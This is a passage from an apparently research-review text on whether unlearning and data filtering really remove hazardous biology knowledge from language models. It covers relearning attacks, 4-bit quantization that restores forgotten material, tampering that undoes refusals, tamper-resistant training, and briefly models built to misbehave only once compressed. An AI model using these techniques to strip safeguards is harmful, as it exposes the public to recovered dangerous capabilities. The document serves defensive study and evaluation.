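Here I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. If I is above zero, the weights still contain some trace of the answer, and unlearning has at best hidden it. In the earlier example, the network with weights (0, 1) has a hidden detector and the one with (0, 0) has none. A language model that never saw the hazardous material would be a real-world counterpart of (0, 0).

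Nobody can calculate this quantity for a large model, so Deeb and Roger estimate it with an attack. They collect independent facts, apply unlearning to all of them, retrain the model on four fifths and test it on the remaining fifth. Because the facts are independent, the model can't learn the tested facts from the retraining. If its accuracy on them recovers, the knowledge must have remained in the weights after unlearning.

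Each of their datasets had 628 facts for retraining and 157 for testing. One consisted of 20th-century events and their dates, and another of exam questions from unrelated subjects. The third was a version of WMDP's biology and cybersecurity questions from which they had removed anything that looked like an overlap, leaving 785 of 3,260. They then calculated:

recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining / accuracy of the original model after the same retraining

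Both accuracies are measured on the held-out facts. The original model gets the same retraining, so practice with the format raises both the numerator and the denominator of the fraction. This addresses the problem in the Rosati test.

On Llama 3 8B, the recovery rate was at least 88% for all three datasets and all three unlearning methods (RMU, gradient difference and training on wrong answers). This includes only versions in which unlearning had reduced the model's accuracy on other material by at most 5%. The rate somewhat overstates recovery, because guessing alone gets a quarter of the answers right. If the original model scored 70%, for example, a rate of 88% would mean a score of about 62%, which is still 81% of the way from guessing to the original. With RMU on the dates, accuracy on the forgotten facts was high after retraining even when the unlearning had been strong enough to reduce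 accuracy on other questions to 25%.

A fourth dataset, of invented people with random birth years, served as a control. A model that had never seen these birthdays scored at most 31.2% on the held-out ones after retraining on the rest, so retraining taught it very little about the held-out birthdays.

The same dataset produced an exception. Deeb and Roger fine-tuned a model on the birthdays, had it unlearn them and then retrained it as before. The recovery rate was below 35% for gradient difference and for training on wrong answers, though it remained high for RMU. So unlearning can sometimes remove recently learned facts, or at least prevent this attack from recovering them. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes shallow changes that are easy to reverse. Models usually learn hazardous biology much earlier, during their main training, so experiments that insert facts in order to remove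 them may make unlearning look better than it is. In an earlier version of the dataset, a few names appeared twice with different birthdays, and retraining on it had recovered the information. The exception was found only after a reviewer asked about the duplicate names.

A low recovery rate would not prove that the knowledge was removed. If the unlearning hid each fact in a separate part of the network, retraining on some facts might leave the others hidden. Deeb and Roger built a model that hid some people's birthdays while still answering questions about others, and retraining raised its accuracy on the hidden ones from 35% to 83%, but this was an artificial case. The test also needs isolated facts, so it doesn't work for a skill such as programming, where practice on one part helps with the rest.

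Other experiments support the view that retraining mostly uncovers knowledge the model still has. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on text from one WMDP subject, even harmless text, restored forgotten knowledge of another. Cybersecurity text cannot have taught the model biology. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) studies small networks whose weights researchers can interpret directly. It finds that fine-tuning on unrelated material moved the weights almost straight back along the path the erasure had taken.

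Evidence is mixed on whether training a language model on unrelated text restores unlearned knowledge. In *Beyond Forgetting*, training on Wikipedia text did not restore it. But *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, describes a case in which ten unrelated examples restored most of the hazardous capabilities of an RMU model. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025), a benchmark study, finds that related text generally damages unlearning more than unrelated tasks do. A customer who fine-tunes a model for another purpose is therefore less likely to restore the knowledge than someone trying to, but can still do so by accident.

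### Newer models and more durable methods

Che and colleagues tested only one model family, at one size, and measured hazardous knowledge with multiple-choice questions. Later studies have found similar weaknesses in other models. In *Where, What, and How to Forget*, Das and Roy (2026) lowered the WMDP-Bio score of Qwen3-8B from 64.8% to 37.8% with a method that changes only a small part of the weights. The knowledge came back more slowly than with other methods, but strong enough fine-tuning could still partly restore it. In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, Ataee and Triantafillou (2026) compared 12 unlearning methods on four models with up to 32 billion weights. Methods that lowered test scores by similar amounts could have very different effects inside the models, and a method's internal effects also varied with the model and the benchmark.

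Refusals are fragile across an even wider range of models. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tried nine kinds of tampering on 21 open-weight models and graded the answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1. Every model scored above 0.74 after the most effective attack, while losing no more than a tenth of its score on a general exam. These models had learned to withhold answers rather than to unlearn them, so the result does not replicate the WMDP-Bio experiment.

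Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, repeated Deeb and Roger's test on Llama-3.1-8B. RMU lowered accuracy on the WMDP-Bio facts from 64.0% to 26.7%, and retraining on other facts brought it back to 49.8%. They also offer an explanation. A model's activations vary a lot in a few directions and only slightly in many others. Existing methods mainly change the directions with high variance, and retraining restores these first. Using a linear approximation of the network, Xiao and colleagues estimate the share of the change in direction k that T steps of retraining reverse:

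share reversed ≈ 1 − exp(−c · σₖ² · T)

Here σₖ² is the variance in that direction and c is a positive constant. If retraining reverses 90% of the change in one direction after 10 steps, it takes 1,000 steps to do the same in a direction with a hundredth of the variance.

Sondej, Yang and Mahdi (2026), in *RepSelect*, found the same pattern and examined what the directions represent. On biology text, high-variance directions correspond to common words and broad terms such as "virus" and "RNA", while low-variance ones respond to specialized details. An unlearning method that changes the high-variance directions damages general abilities and removes little that is specific to the hazardous material. Fine-tuning on similar text then changes the same directions and reverses the unlearning.

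Both teams therefore developed methods that avoid the high-variance directions, with much better results. In the strongest version that Xiao and colleagues tested on WMDP-Bio with their main settings, retraining raised accuracy only from 22.8% to 26.4%, and the model's score on a general exam was within a point of the original. With RepSelect, the probability that Llama 3.1 8B gave the correct answers on held-out biology facts rose from 0.017 to 0.033. RepSelect also outperformed five common methods on Qwen 3.5 9B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, and an attack designed with knowledge of the method recovered less than ordinary fine-tuning did.

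These results count against any general claim that unlearning can only hide knowledge, but each was tested only up to a certain amount of retraining. In the RepSelect experiment on WMDP-Bio, the attacker made ten passes over 282 short texts, far less training than the 10,000 steps that O'Brien and colleagues used against their own models. A model that resists retraining may also be vulnerable to other changes to its weights, since rounding alone can restore knowledge that some unlearning methods had seemed to remove.

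## Compression that restores removed knowledge

In some unlearned models, quantization restores the removed knowledge without any training. Fine-tuning can also recover it, but requires data and some training.

### Rounding intervals

Quantization maps every weight within an interval to the same number. On a grid with a spacing of 0.1, all weights from 0.35 up to 0.45 become 0.4. Suppose a weight of 0.42 helps a model recall a fact, and unlearning moves it to 0.38. Before compression, the two models differ and can give different answers. After rounding, the weight is 0.4 in both. If the same happens to every weight that unlearning changed, the compressed unlearned model is identical to the compressed original and has whatever knowledge the original keeps after compression. This is the reverse of what happened with the toy networks, whose outputs were equal until training made them differ.

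Real quantizers don't use one grid for the whole model. They divide the weights into blocks, for instance of 64, and give each block its own scale. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, define the spacing of the grid, or step size, as:

Δ = max|w| / 2^(N − 1)

Here max|w| is the largest absolute weight in the block and N is the number of bits. If the largest weight is 0.8, the step at 4 bits is 0.8 / 8 = 0.1, as in the example. If it is 0.48, the step is 0.06, so 0.42 stays the same, 0.38 becomes 0.36, and the unlearning survives. If one unusually large weight raises the maximum to 4, the step is 0.5 and both weights become 0.5. The same change can therefore survive in one block and vanish in another. Using more bits also makes the step smaller. At 8 bits, the block with a largest weight of 0.8 has a step of 0.00625, and the two weights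 remain distinct, at about 0.419 and 0.381.

A change smaller than the step size can survive rounding, contrary to what Zhang and colleagues write. A weight that moves by the same 0.04, but from 0.46 to 0.42, crosses the boundary at 0.45, so its rounded value drops from 0.5 to 0.4. If weights lie at random positions within their rounding intervals, changing each by a hundredth of a step moves about one rounded weight in a hundred, by a full step. The average change over many weights is then about the same as before rounding, but it comes entirely from a few weights that each move a hundred times too far. Only an experiment can show whether the rounded model has still forgotten anything.

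### Forgetting before and after rounding

Zhang and colleagues tested two 7-billion-parameter models from MUSE, an unlearning benchmark. One had been fine-tuned on BBC news articles and the other on the Harry Potter novels and pages from a fan wiki. The task was to remove knowledge of some of the articles from the first model and of the novels from the second, while keeping the rest.

The experiment used two basic unlearning methods. Gradient ascent runs ordinary training in reverse, which makes the model worse at predicting the unwanted text. Negative preference optimization (NPO) treats that text as examples of bad answers and makes them less likely than they were in the original model. Either method can ruin a model, so Zhang and colleagues also combined each with either further training on the text to keep or a penalty when the model's predictions on that text drift from the original's.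 Including the two basic methods used alone, they tested six methods.

The table shows results for the novels. Recall measures how closely the model's continuation of a passage matches the real text, and retained knowledge measures how well the model answers questions about the wiki. Higher numbers mean more of each.

| Model | Recall, full precision | Recall, 8 bits | Recall, 4 bits | Retained knowledge, full precision | Retained knowledge, 4 bits |
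|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.8 | 99.0 | 85.3 | 66.9 | 50.5 |
| Never trained on the novels | 14.3 | – | 13.6 | 74.5 | 62.0 |
| Gradient ascent alone | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Gradient ascent + training on kept text | 0.0 | 0.8 | 17.9 | 44.2 | 51.9 |
| Gradient ascent + penalty | 13.0 | 12.4 | 75.6 | 33.7 | 51.3 |
| NPO alone | 0.0 | 0.0 | 7.0 | 0.0 | 17.8 |
| NPO + training on kept text | 0.4 | 0.9 | 66.0 | 58.6 | 53.2 |
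| NPO + penalty | 12.4 | 11.7 | 70.9 | 35.1 | 50.4 |

Rounding to 8 bits hardly changed recall, but at 4 bits three of the four protected models could again recite much of the novels. Rounding did not increase recall in the model that had never trained on them, so the knowledge must have come from the unlearned weights. The scores for retained knowledge also suggest that rounding reversed the unlearning. The original model's score fell from 66.9 to 50.5, as expected from lossy compression, while the score of the model unlearned with gradient ascent and a penalty rose from 33.7 to 51.3, which left the two almost equal.

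Zhang and colleagues calculate that this model retained 13% of the knowledge at full precision (13.0 / 99.8) and 89% at 4 bits (75.6 / 85.3). The 4-bit figure is relative to the original model at 4 bits, which had itself lost some recall to rounding. Averaged over the methods with a protection, they report 21% at full precision and 83% at 4 bits. *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) gives 13% and 54% for the news model. Those figures match Zhang and colleagues' recall scores when both are divided by the full-precision original's score. The choice of standard changes the size of the effect considerably, but recall rises steeply with either one.

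GPTQ and AWQ, two more advanced 4-bit methods that use sample text to reduce rounding errors, restored about the same amount of knowledge in the news model as simple rounding did. On a separate benchmark about famous people, 4-bit rounding raised a gradient-ascent model's score on fill-in-the-blank questions from 46.1 to 64.6, compared with 85.9 for the original model.

### Why useful models are vulnerable

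An unlearning method has to remove one body of knowledge without affecting the rest, and the easiest way to protect the rest is to change the weights very little. Zhang and colleagues note that MUSE uses a learning rate of at most 0.00001, while the main training of Llama 3 8B peaked at 0.0003, thirty times that limit. The protections then pull the model back toward its original behavior on the text to keep. The resulting weights are so close to the originals that rounding to 4 bits often gives both the same values. Gradient ascent alone kept recall at zero at 4 bits, but that model was useless in every format.

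Wang and colleagues explain the fragility by curvature. Rounding shifts the weights by some error δ, and for a small δ the loss changes by approximately:

g · δ + ½ · δᵀHδ

where g is the slope of the loss and H the matrix of its curvatures. They plotted the loss around an unlearned news model and found that the loss on the forgotten articles changed much more sharply than the loss on the retained ones. A rounding error that barely affects the model's general performance can therefore move it out of the narrow region in which it seems to have forgotten. This does not conflict with the account based on rounding intervals. That account explains why the rounded weights end up near the original, while curvature explains why such a small move matters so much.

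### A remedy and its cost

If small changes are the problem, larger ones should help, so Zhang and colleagues raised the learning rate tenfold, to 0.0001. To limit the damage, they updated only the parts of the network with the largest gradients on the unwanted text. In the experiments on the novels, these were the top 10% or 1%. They call this method SURE.

SURE lowered 4-bit recall of the novels from 75.6 to 16.4 for gradient ascent with a penalty, and from 66.0 to 0.0 for NPO with training on kept text. The 16.4 is close to the 13.6 scored by the model never trained on the novels. But SURE also lowered retained knowledge at 4 bits, from 51.3 to 35.5 and from 53.2 to 43.2 respectively. One model trained with SURE scored zero on a test of general factual questions, while the original scored 9.1. For NPO with a penalty, SURE stopped most of the recitation, but the compressed model answered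 questions about the novels slightly better than before (36.9 against 34.2). Zhang and colleagues warn that the results depend heavily on the training settings.

Later remedies reduce this drawback. In *Downgrade to Upgrade*, Lang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reproduced the recovery at 4 bits and found that cruder optimizers resist it better. One uses only the sign of each gradient, and another uses no gradients and instead estimates the slope by trying small random changes to the weights. On its own, the gradient-free method forgot less at full precision and left the least useful model, but when alternated with Adam, it forgot well before and after compression. Wang and colleagues simulated rounding on about 0.1% of the weights during unlearning and trained only the layers most involved in forgetting. With gradient ascent plus a penalty, this lowered the news model's 4-bit score on questions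 about the forgotten articles from 50.9 to 33.0, compared with SURE's 34.6. Its retained-knowledge score was 38.9, above SURE's 32.5 but below the 45.8 without any remedy.

Abitante, Pasquali and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation*, unlearn through LoRA, which tolerates higher learning rates, and merge the correction into the model before rounding. For NPO with training on kept text, this lowered 4-bit recall of the novels from 41.2 to 20.3 and raised retained knowledge from 50.2 to 58.1.

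Abitante and colleagues used the same six methods and benchmark as Zhang and colleagues, but when they rounded their comparison models, which were fully fine-tuned, to 4 bits, no score for recall or knowledge of the forgotten text rose by more than 1.4 points. Some of those models had forgotten little before rounding, but others had forgotten the passages completely and still could not recite them afterward. So 4-bit compression doesn't always restore removed knowledge, even for a given method.

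Larger comparisons are also mixed. Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025), in *OpenUnlearning*, analyzed about 400 unlearned models with 1 billion weights each. They found that rounding to 4 bits did not generally cause a jump in how closely the models' answers matched the forgotten ones. The probability of the correct answer was less stable, as were tests that guess whether a text was in the training data. *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (2026) reports that rounding lowered some knowledge scores in many of 150 unlearned models. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) reports that rounding raised one forgetting score of SimNPO, a variant of NPO, from 0 to 71.27, but lowered all four scores of RMU. In contrast, Zhang and colleagues had found that RMU's recall of the novels rose from 14.2 to 50.5.

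The evidence of recovery is weaker for hazardous knowledge than for novels and news. *KUDA* (2026) and *Hallucination-Guided Unlearning* (2026) tested two newer methods and found little or no recovery on WMDP after compression. On WMDP-Bio, Sondej and colleagues rounded models to 4 bits in blocks of 64 weights, and this did not recover more than fine-tuning on related text for any unlearning method. For their own method, RepSelect, rounding raised the probability of correct answers by at most 0.1 points. Rounding is therefore usually a weaker attack than fine-tuning on this kind of knowledge, but ordinary users do it without intending to attack anything.

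### One test result for each format

A test result applies only to the numerical format in which the evaluator ran the model, because a model's 4-bit version computes a different function from its 16-bit version. Researchers have also built models that look harmless at full precision and misbehave once compressed. In terms of R(θ, B), even a tiny budget allows rounding, since it requires no hazardous data or training.

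In *DurableUn*, Khan and Sohel (2026) call a model (ε, P)-durable if its accuracy on the forgotten material is at most ε in every format in a named set P, such as 16-bit, 8-bit and 4-bit. Their method meets this standard with ε = 0.047, but its accuracy on the material it should retain is only 0.045, compared with about 0.52 for ordinary methods. Durability claims therefore need to be reported with a measure of usefulness.

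Testing every format works for the ones that developers release themselves, because the list is short and each extra test repeats one they already know how to run. A company that serves its model at 4 bits can evaluate that version, and a regulator can insist on testing the version that customers use. The developer can also redo the unlearning for each format. *Hallucination-Guided Unlearning* reports an average hazardous-knowledge score of 25.1% for its method applied directly to an 8-bit model, and 25.4% for a model compressed after unlearning. The difference is tiny, but the developer can choose whichever version tests better.

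The reply fails for formats that other people make. Casper and colleagues write that open-weight models often pass through many stages of modification and redistribution in different countries. At any stage, someone can choose a new bit width, block size or rounding method, or fine-tune the model before compressing it, whether or not the law requires them to test the result. The original developer can at least test the popular formats. The similar results for simple rounding, GPTQ and AWQ suggest that a few such tests would catch many problems.

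Whether compression restores removed knowledge can depend on how the model is compressed. Khan and Sohel trained a LoRA correction to make Llama-3-8B-Instruct forget certain material. When they simulated rounding the correction to 4 bits, accuracy on that material rose from 0.028 to 0.262 for the model unlearned with gradient ascent. When they merged the correction into the model and compressed the merged model to 4 bits, they did not see this recovery. An evaluator who tested only the merged version would have missed the recovery.

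The weights give some information about compression formats that nobody has tested. *Forgetting Only What Matters* (2026) takes the weights that unlearning changed and measures the share whose rounded values also changed. A developer who has kept the original model can calculate this share for any rounding grid without running either model. A low share suggests that compression may restore the knowledge. A high share is weaker evidence of safety, because the weights can round to new values and still encode the same facts.

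## Models trained without hazardous data

Unlearning starts from a model that already has the hazardous knowledge. A developer can instead keep hazardous text out of the training data, so the model never learns it. O'Brien and colleagues tested this in August 2025 by training language models from scratch on filtered data. On one version of WMDP-Bio, a filtered model and an unlearned model got exactly the same score. The unlearned model regained its knowledge after a little fine-tuning, while the filtered model was still behind after 10,000 steps.

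### A filter in two stages

The training data contained more than 400 million documents, so the first stage of the filter was a word search that took little compute. A language model extracted about 6,000 technical terms from papers on hazardous biology, all of them rare in other text. About 91% of documents contained fewer than two of these terms and went straight into the training data.

The second stage is a classifier, a small language model that estimates how likely a document is to contain hazardous biology. It reads only the documents that the word search flagged. O'Brien and colleagues trained it on about 198,000 labeled examples. Most of the expert-labeled examples were scientific papers, but the same facts can appear on the web in a lecture or an exam, so they added copies of the papers rewritten in those forms. Building the filter and running both stages on all the data took 0.83%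 as much computation as training the model.

Each model has 6.9 billion weights and trained on 550 billion tokens in two phases, first 500 billion tokens of general web text and then 50 billion with more scientific and instructional material. The strong filter skips the classifier and discards every flagged document, which removes 8.4% of the documents in the first phase and 9.4% in the second. The weak filter uses the classifier in the second phase and removes only 5.0% of that phase's documents. The filtered models trained on a little of the remaining text twice, so all the models trained on the same number of tokens.

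EleutherAI's page for its model *deep-ignorance-unfiltered* lists scores for the whole model family. The two WMDP-Bio columns use O'Brien and colleagues' stricter versions of the test, in which the answers are harder to guess from the options. The last column averages four general tests, including MMLU.

| Model | WMDP-Bio, multiple choice | WMDP-Bio, answers rated separately | MMLU | General average |
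|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% | 56.1% |
| Unfiltered, then unlearned | 27.4% | 24.4% | 42.7% | 56.4% |
| Weak filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% | 57.9% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% | 55.5% |
| Strong filter, then unlearned | 27.8% | 24.0% | 42.1% | 56.6% |

The strong filter lowers the score to chance when the answers are rated separately. In the multiple-choice version, the score stays ten points above chance, so the model either retains some of the knowledge or has some skill at eliminating options. General ability hardly suffers, even though the filter removes nearly a tenth of the documents. A much lighter filter, which removed about 1% of documents in the first phase and 2% in the second, still produced more than half of the drop in the separately rated version, lowering the score to 29.4%.

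To save computation for the filtering experiments, O'Brien and colleagues trained the unfiltered model only until it reached 50% on the full WMDP-Bio test, so there was not much hazardous knowledge to remove. We can't tell from these models how well the same filter would work on a much more capable one.

### Equal scores, different histories

The unlearned model in the second row was trained with circuit breaking, also called representation rerouting, which Che and colleagues tested, and against disturbances to its activations. It answered 263 of the 1,076 separately rated questions correctly, the same number as the strong-filter model. It scored eight points lower than that model on the multiple-choice version, so an evaluator with both results would have picked it as the safer model.

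O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on two passes through 24,453 papers about hazardous biology, totaling 305 million tokens and up to 10,000 steps. The models with circuit breaking returned to the level of the unfiltered model after a small amount of this training. The filtered models also improved, and they "withstood" 10,000 steps only in the sense that they still scored below the unfiltered model at the end. O'Brien and colleagues call this resistance rather than robustness because they do not expect filtering to hold against an arbitrary amount of good data.

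Fine-tuning on Wikipedia text gave a clearer result. It broke the unlearned models' protection but did not change the filtered models' scores on hazardous biology. The filtered models serve as a control. Since the text taught them nothing that helped on the test, it can hardly have taught the unlearned models the answers, which must already have been in those models' weights.

Equal scores on one test do not make the two models functionally equivalent, and an evaluator with more tests could distinguish them. But the other tests of outputs that O'Brien and colleagues ran would often have favored the model whose safeguards are easier to remove by fine-tuning. The unlearned model did better on the multiple-choice questions, and circuit breaking, unlike filtering, also stopped models from using hazardous text placed in the prompt.

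Rosati and colleagues included the strong-filter model when they retested nine unlearning methods. At one learning rate, the unlearned models exceeded 60% on WMDP-Bio after 23 to 70 training steps on average, while the filtered model had reached only 47.6% when the runs stopped at step 510. At a higher rate, the unlearned models took 20 to 66 steps to exceed 60%, and the filtered model took about 126.

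The filtered model was again slower, but 126 steps is far fewer than 10,000. Part of the reason is that Rosati and colleagues trained on questions instead of papers, which also gives practice with the format, and tested on the full benchmark, including questions that a model can guess from the options. The comparison with the unlearned models is also not quite fair, because those came from Llama 3.1, a stronger model, and started at 20% to 34%, whereas the filtered model started at 41%. The filtered model's unfiltered twin reached only about 50%, so to pass 60% the filtered model had to learn more than the filter had removed. The figures of 126 and 10,000 each describe R(θ, B) for one kind of fine-tuning and one threshold, not the model's tamper resistance in general.

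### What the training data reveals about the weights

Deeb and Roger's measure of what the weights θ contain about a fact Y, the mutual information I(θ, Y), helps explain why the history of a model matters. Training turns a dataset D into weights, and the developer's other choices, such as the random starting weights, have nothing to do with Y. Anything the weights contain about Y must therefore have come through the data:

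I(θ, Y) ≤ I(D, Y)

This is an instance of the data-processing inequality from information theory, which states that processing data cannot increase the information it contains about another variable. If nothing in D depends on Y, the right-hand side is zero, so no prompt, rounding method or fine-tuning on unrelated text can recover the fact.

Testing a model's outputs gives only a lower bound on its knowledge. A correct answer shows that the knowledge is there, but a model can also answer wrongly when it has knowledge it doesn't use. Training history therefore provides evidence about the weights that a test score doesn't, and it is most useful when the score is low and hard to interpret.

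In practice the right-hand side is small at best, because filters miss documents and a model may work out a fact from text that the filter rightly kept. Casper and colleagues point to research in which language models inferred general knowledge from scattered pieces of training data, and they leave open whether unsafe capabilities can emerge in this way from data that a filter has approved. The inequality also does not bound how quickly a model would learn the fact from someone who has the hazardous text. Only a fine-tuning experiment can measure that.

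Outsiders face a further difficulty because a model's weights come without a record of its training data. O'Brien and colleagues surveyed companies' published statements about filtering and found that no company explained precisely what it had filtered, how much, or how it had checked the result. A developer's statement alone that it filtered the data is weak evidence, especially as OpenAI's filtering for gpt-oss appears to have been ineffective. EleutherAI's release is much better in this respect because its code, main training data and intermediate versions of most models are available to download, though it withheld the documents that the filter removed.

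### Where filtering falls short

A model trained without hazardous data can still use hazardous information supplied in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of hazardous biology papers and asked each one with and without the abstract. The filtered model scored close to chance without the abstract but nearly as well as the unfiltered model with it, so a search tool that finds the right paper could make up for much of what the filter removed. Someone with such a tool could also read the paper directly, which limits how much the model adds. Applying circuit breaking to the filtered models mostly stopped them from using the abstracts, but no combination of defenses held up when a model was fine-tuned and then given the abstracts with the questions.

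A company that keeps its weights private could make use of the same weakness by serving one model to everyone and giving only vetted researchers access to a database of sensitive papers.

Filtering also seems to work better for some targets than others. Two earlier teams removed toxic or otherwise harmful text from training data, and after safety training their models were sometimes easier to manipulate with prompts than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works better on knowledge than on propensities. A technical fact is precise and appears in few documents, so a filter can remove them. Being rude or complying with a harmful request takes no precise knowledge, and a model can learn to do it from almost any text. Casper and colleagues similarly read the evidence as showing that filtering works for whole fields of science or engineering, but less well for toxicity,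 refusal or narrow scientific topics. They consider it an open question whether filtering can work for computer security, where attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge.

Fine-tuning on enough hazardous data can still teach a model the knowledge left out of its training. Since extra fine-tuning steps cost little, O'Brien and colleagues hope that the cost of the data will be the obstacle. They note that making the WMDP questions and datasets cost over $200,000, and that truly dangerous material would be harder to collect. This obstacle seems plausible for a lone amateur, but much less so for a state or for a laboratory that already has the papers. It also disappears for everyone once one person publishes a good dataset or a retrained model.

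A last problem is that filters misclassify documents. According to Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, O'Brien and colleagues' hazardous-biology filter has a precision of 44% when it catches 98% of the hazardous documents, so more than half of what it removes is harmless and 2% of the hazardous documents still get through. Larger models can learn more from fewer examples, so the documents the filter misses may matter more as models grow.

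### Finer filters and removable weights

One response is to remove words instead of whole documents. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights and tried to keep them ignorant of medicine, as a stand-in for something dangerous. In one version the model still sees the medical tokens but does not learn to predict them. In another, a blank marker replaces them. To measure the effect, Rathi and Radford ask how much computation an unfiltered model would need to become equally good at predicting medical text:

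slowdown = computation used on the filtered model / computation an unfiltered model needs for the same loss

For the largest model, the slowdown was about 30x with document filtering and over 7,000x with blanked-out tokens. The slowdown grew with model size under both methods, which is encouraging for using them on larger models.

Resistance to fine-tuning improved by much less. To bring the 1.8-billion-weight model up to the unfiltered level on medical text, an attacker needed 13 times as many tokens after blanking as after unlearning with RMU, but only 1.5 times as many after document filtering. O'Brien and colleagues found a far larger advantage for document filtering. The two studies differ in subject, model and measure of success, and nobody has yet worked out which of these differences matters. Filtering beat unlearning in each of these experiments, but by very different factors.

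Rathi and Radford also tested whether a model must know a subject to refuse questions about it. After the same refusal training, the model trained with blanked-out tokens refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable increase in refusals elsewhere. The document-filtered model refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones.

Shilov and colleagues let the model learn the unwanted subject, but only in weights that they later delete. They reserve a small part of the network for this purpose. Training on text labeled as part of that subject changes only the reserved weights. On some of the text labeled harmless, they switch the reserved weights off so that the rest of the network learns to work without them. The remaining text trains the whole network as usual. After training, they set the reserved weights to zero.

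This helps with hazardous text that nobody has labeled. Once the reserved weights handle the subject, unlabeled text about it mostly changes those weights too. In one model trained on English and Spanish stories, Spanish was the unwanted subject, and 144 million tokens of it were unlabeled. A filter would have missed them, and the model would have learned from them all. After the reserved weights were deleted, the model was only as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 tokens of it, or 0.7% of the unlabeled amount.

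They then removed biology knowledge from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia and measured how much fine-tuning it took to restore that knowledge to the level of an ordinary model.

| Method | Steps to recover | Tokens of biology text |
|---|---|---|
| Unlearning with RMU | 50 | 13 million |
| Filtering out biology | 325 | 85 million |
| Filtering out biology and related subjects | 350 | 92 million |
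| Deleting reserved weights | 350 | 92 million |

Deleting the reserved weights thus matched the stricter filter, and the model kept some of the medical and chemical knowledge that the filter removed. The method required 5% to 6% more computation to reach the same general ability. Its small lead over the weaker filter may not be real, since it disappeared in the later stages of fine-tuning when Shilov and colleagues compared models of equal general ability. The models were too small to give meaningful results on WMDP, and they expect the method to be vulnerable, like filtering, to text supplied in the prompt.

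*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) applies the same family of methods to larger models, with 8 billion weights in reinforcement learning and 32 billion in fine-tuning, but it targets unwanted behaviors rather than hazardous knowledge. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) works with mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of many parallel subnetworks called experts. Its method trains hazardous knowledge into designated experts that the developer can remove. The original experts train on general text without the designated experts, so the hazardous knowledge they already have should decay. Because the original experts once learned this material, their training history does not guarantee that it is gone, and the method needs the same relearning tests as any other form of unlearning.

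O'Brien and colleagues tried adding documents with deliberately false biology to the training data, but this gave no convincing benefit over filtering alone and often raised the models' WMDP-Bio scores. *DETER* (2026) tests a related idea, that training on the text a filter would exclude can make a model harder to fine-tune on that subject. It tunes the attacker's learning rate and measures how much fine-tuning the model needs to catch up with a matching unfiltered model. This avoids the mismatched starting points and fixed 60% target in Rosati and colleagues' comparison.

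## Tamper-resistant training and the tests that followed it

Data filtering is an option only for a developer who is about to train a model from scratch. For finished models, researchers have tried simulating attacks during further training. They fine-tune the model as an attacker would, measure how well the attack works, and adjust the weights so that the next one works less well. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi et al., 2024) introduced the best-known method of this kind, TAR (tampering attack resistance), and initially reported that it withstood up to 5,000 steps of fine-tuning. Other researchers later undid it in 1,000 steps or fewer, in some cases by repeating the original attacks.

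### A simulated attacker inside the training

TAR begins with ordinary unlearning. The developer trains the model to replace its usual activations on hazardous text with random vectors, one for each token. This lowers the WMDP-Bio score of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 70.5% to 27.3%, but fine-tuning brings it back to 61.6% on average.

The second stage consists of two loops, one inside the other. The inner loop takes the current weights and fine-tunes them for 64 steps to recover the hazardous knowledge. The outer loop measures how far this attack succeeded, goes back to the weights from before the attack, and changes them so that the same attack would work less well. It also trains on harmless text to keep the model useful. Tamirisa and colleagues repeat this 750 times. The outer loop minimizes:

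λ_TR · E[L_TR(attack(θ))] + λ_retain · L_retain(θ)

Here attack(θ) is the weights after a simulated attack, and E is the average over a set of such attacks. L_TR is low when the attack has failed, and L_retain is low when the model still handles harmless text well. The two λs weight these aims and are 4 and 1 in the main experiment. The first term plays a similar role to R(θ, B), but R takes the worst result of any change within the budget, while TAR takes the average over the attacks its developers included.

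L_retain is the usual error in predicting harmless text plus the squared distance between the model's current activations on that text and its activations before the second stage.

L_TR was harder to choose. Tamirisa and colleagues first tried to raise the attacker's own loss, but it shot up in the first few steps of the simulated attack and then fell again, so the attacker only had to keep training. They therefore defined L_TR as the negative of the model's entropy on hazardous text after the attack. Entropy is highest when the model considers every possible next token equally likely. With this choice, the attacker's loss eventually stayed high through all 64 steps.

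An exact gradient for the outer loop would take a great deal of computation. If attack(θ) = θ + δ, the change δ depends on θ, because an attack that starts from different weights takes a different path. TAR instead treats δ as fixed, computing the gradient of L_TR at θ + δ and applying it to θ. It also reuses points along each simulated attack, so one run of 64 steps serves as several shorter ones.

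In the revised version of their paper, Tamirisa and colleagues tested the result with 26 fine-tuning attacks, most of them 500 steps long. The average WMDP-Bio score rose only from 28.1% to 35.2%, but general knowledge, measured by accuracy on MMLU questions outside the hazardous subjects, fell from 67.3% to 54.7%. With a gentler setting, λ_TR = 1, that accuracy was 62.5%, but the average WMDP-Bio score after an attack rose to 39.9%.

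TAR has an advantage over SpecDef, which blocks all fine-tuning, because a TAR model can still learn harmless material. When Tamirisa and colleagues fine-tuned a TAR model on economics texts, its accuracy on economics questions rose from 59.7% to 64.7%, while its WMDP-Bio score rose by only two points.

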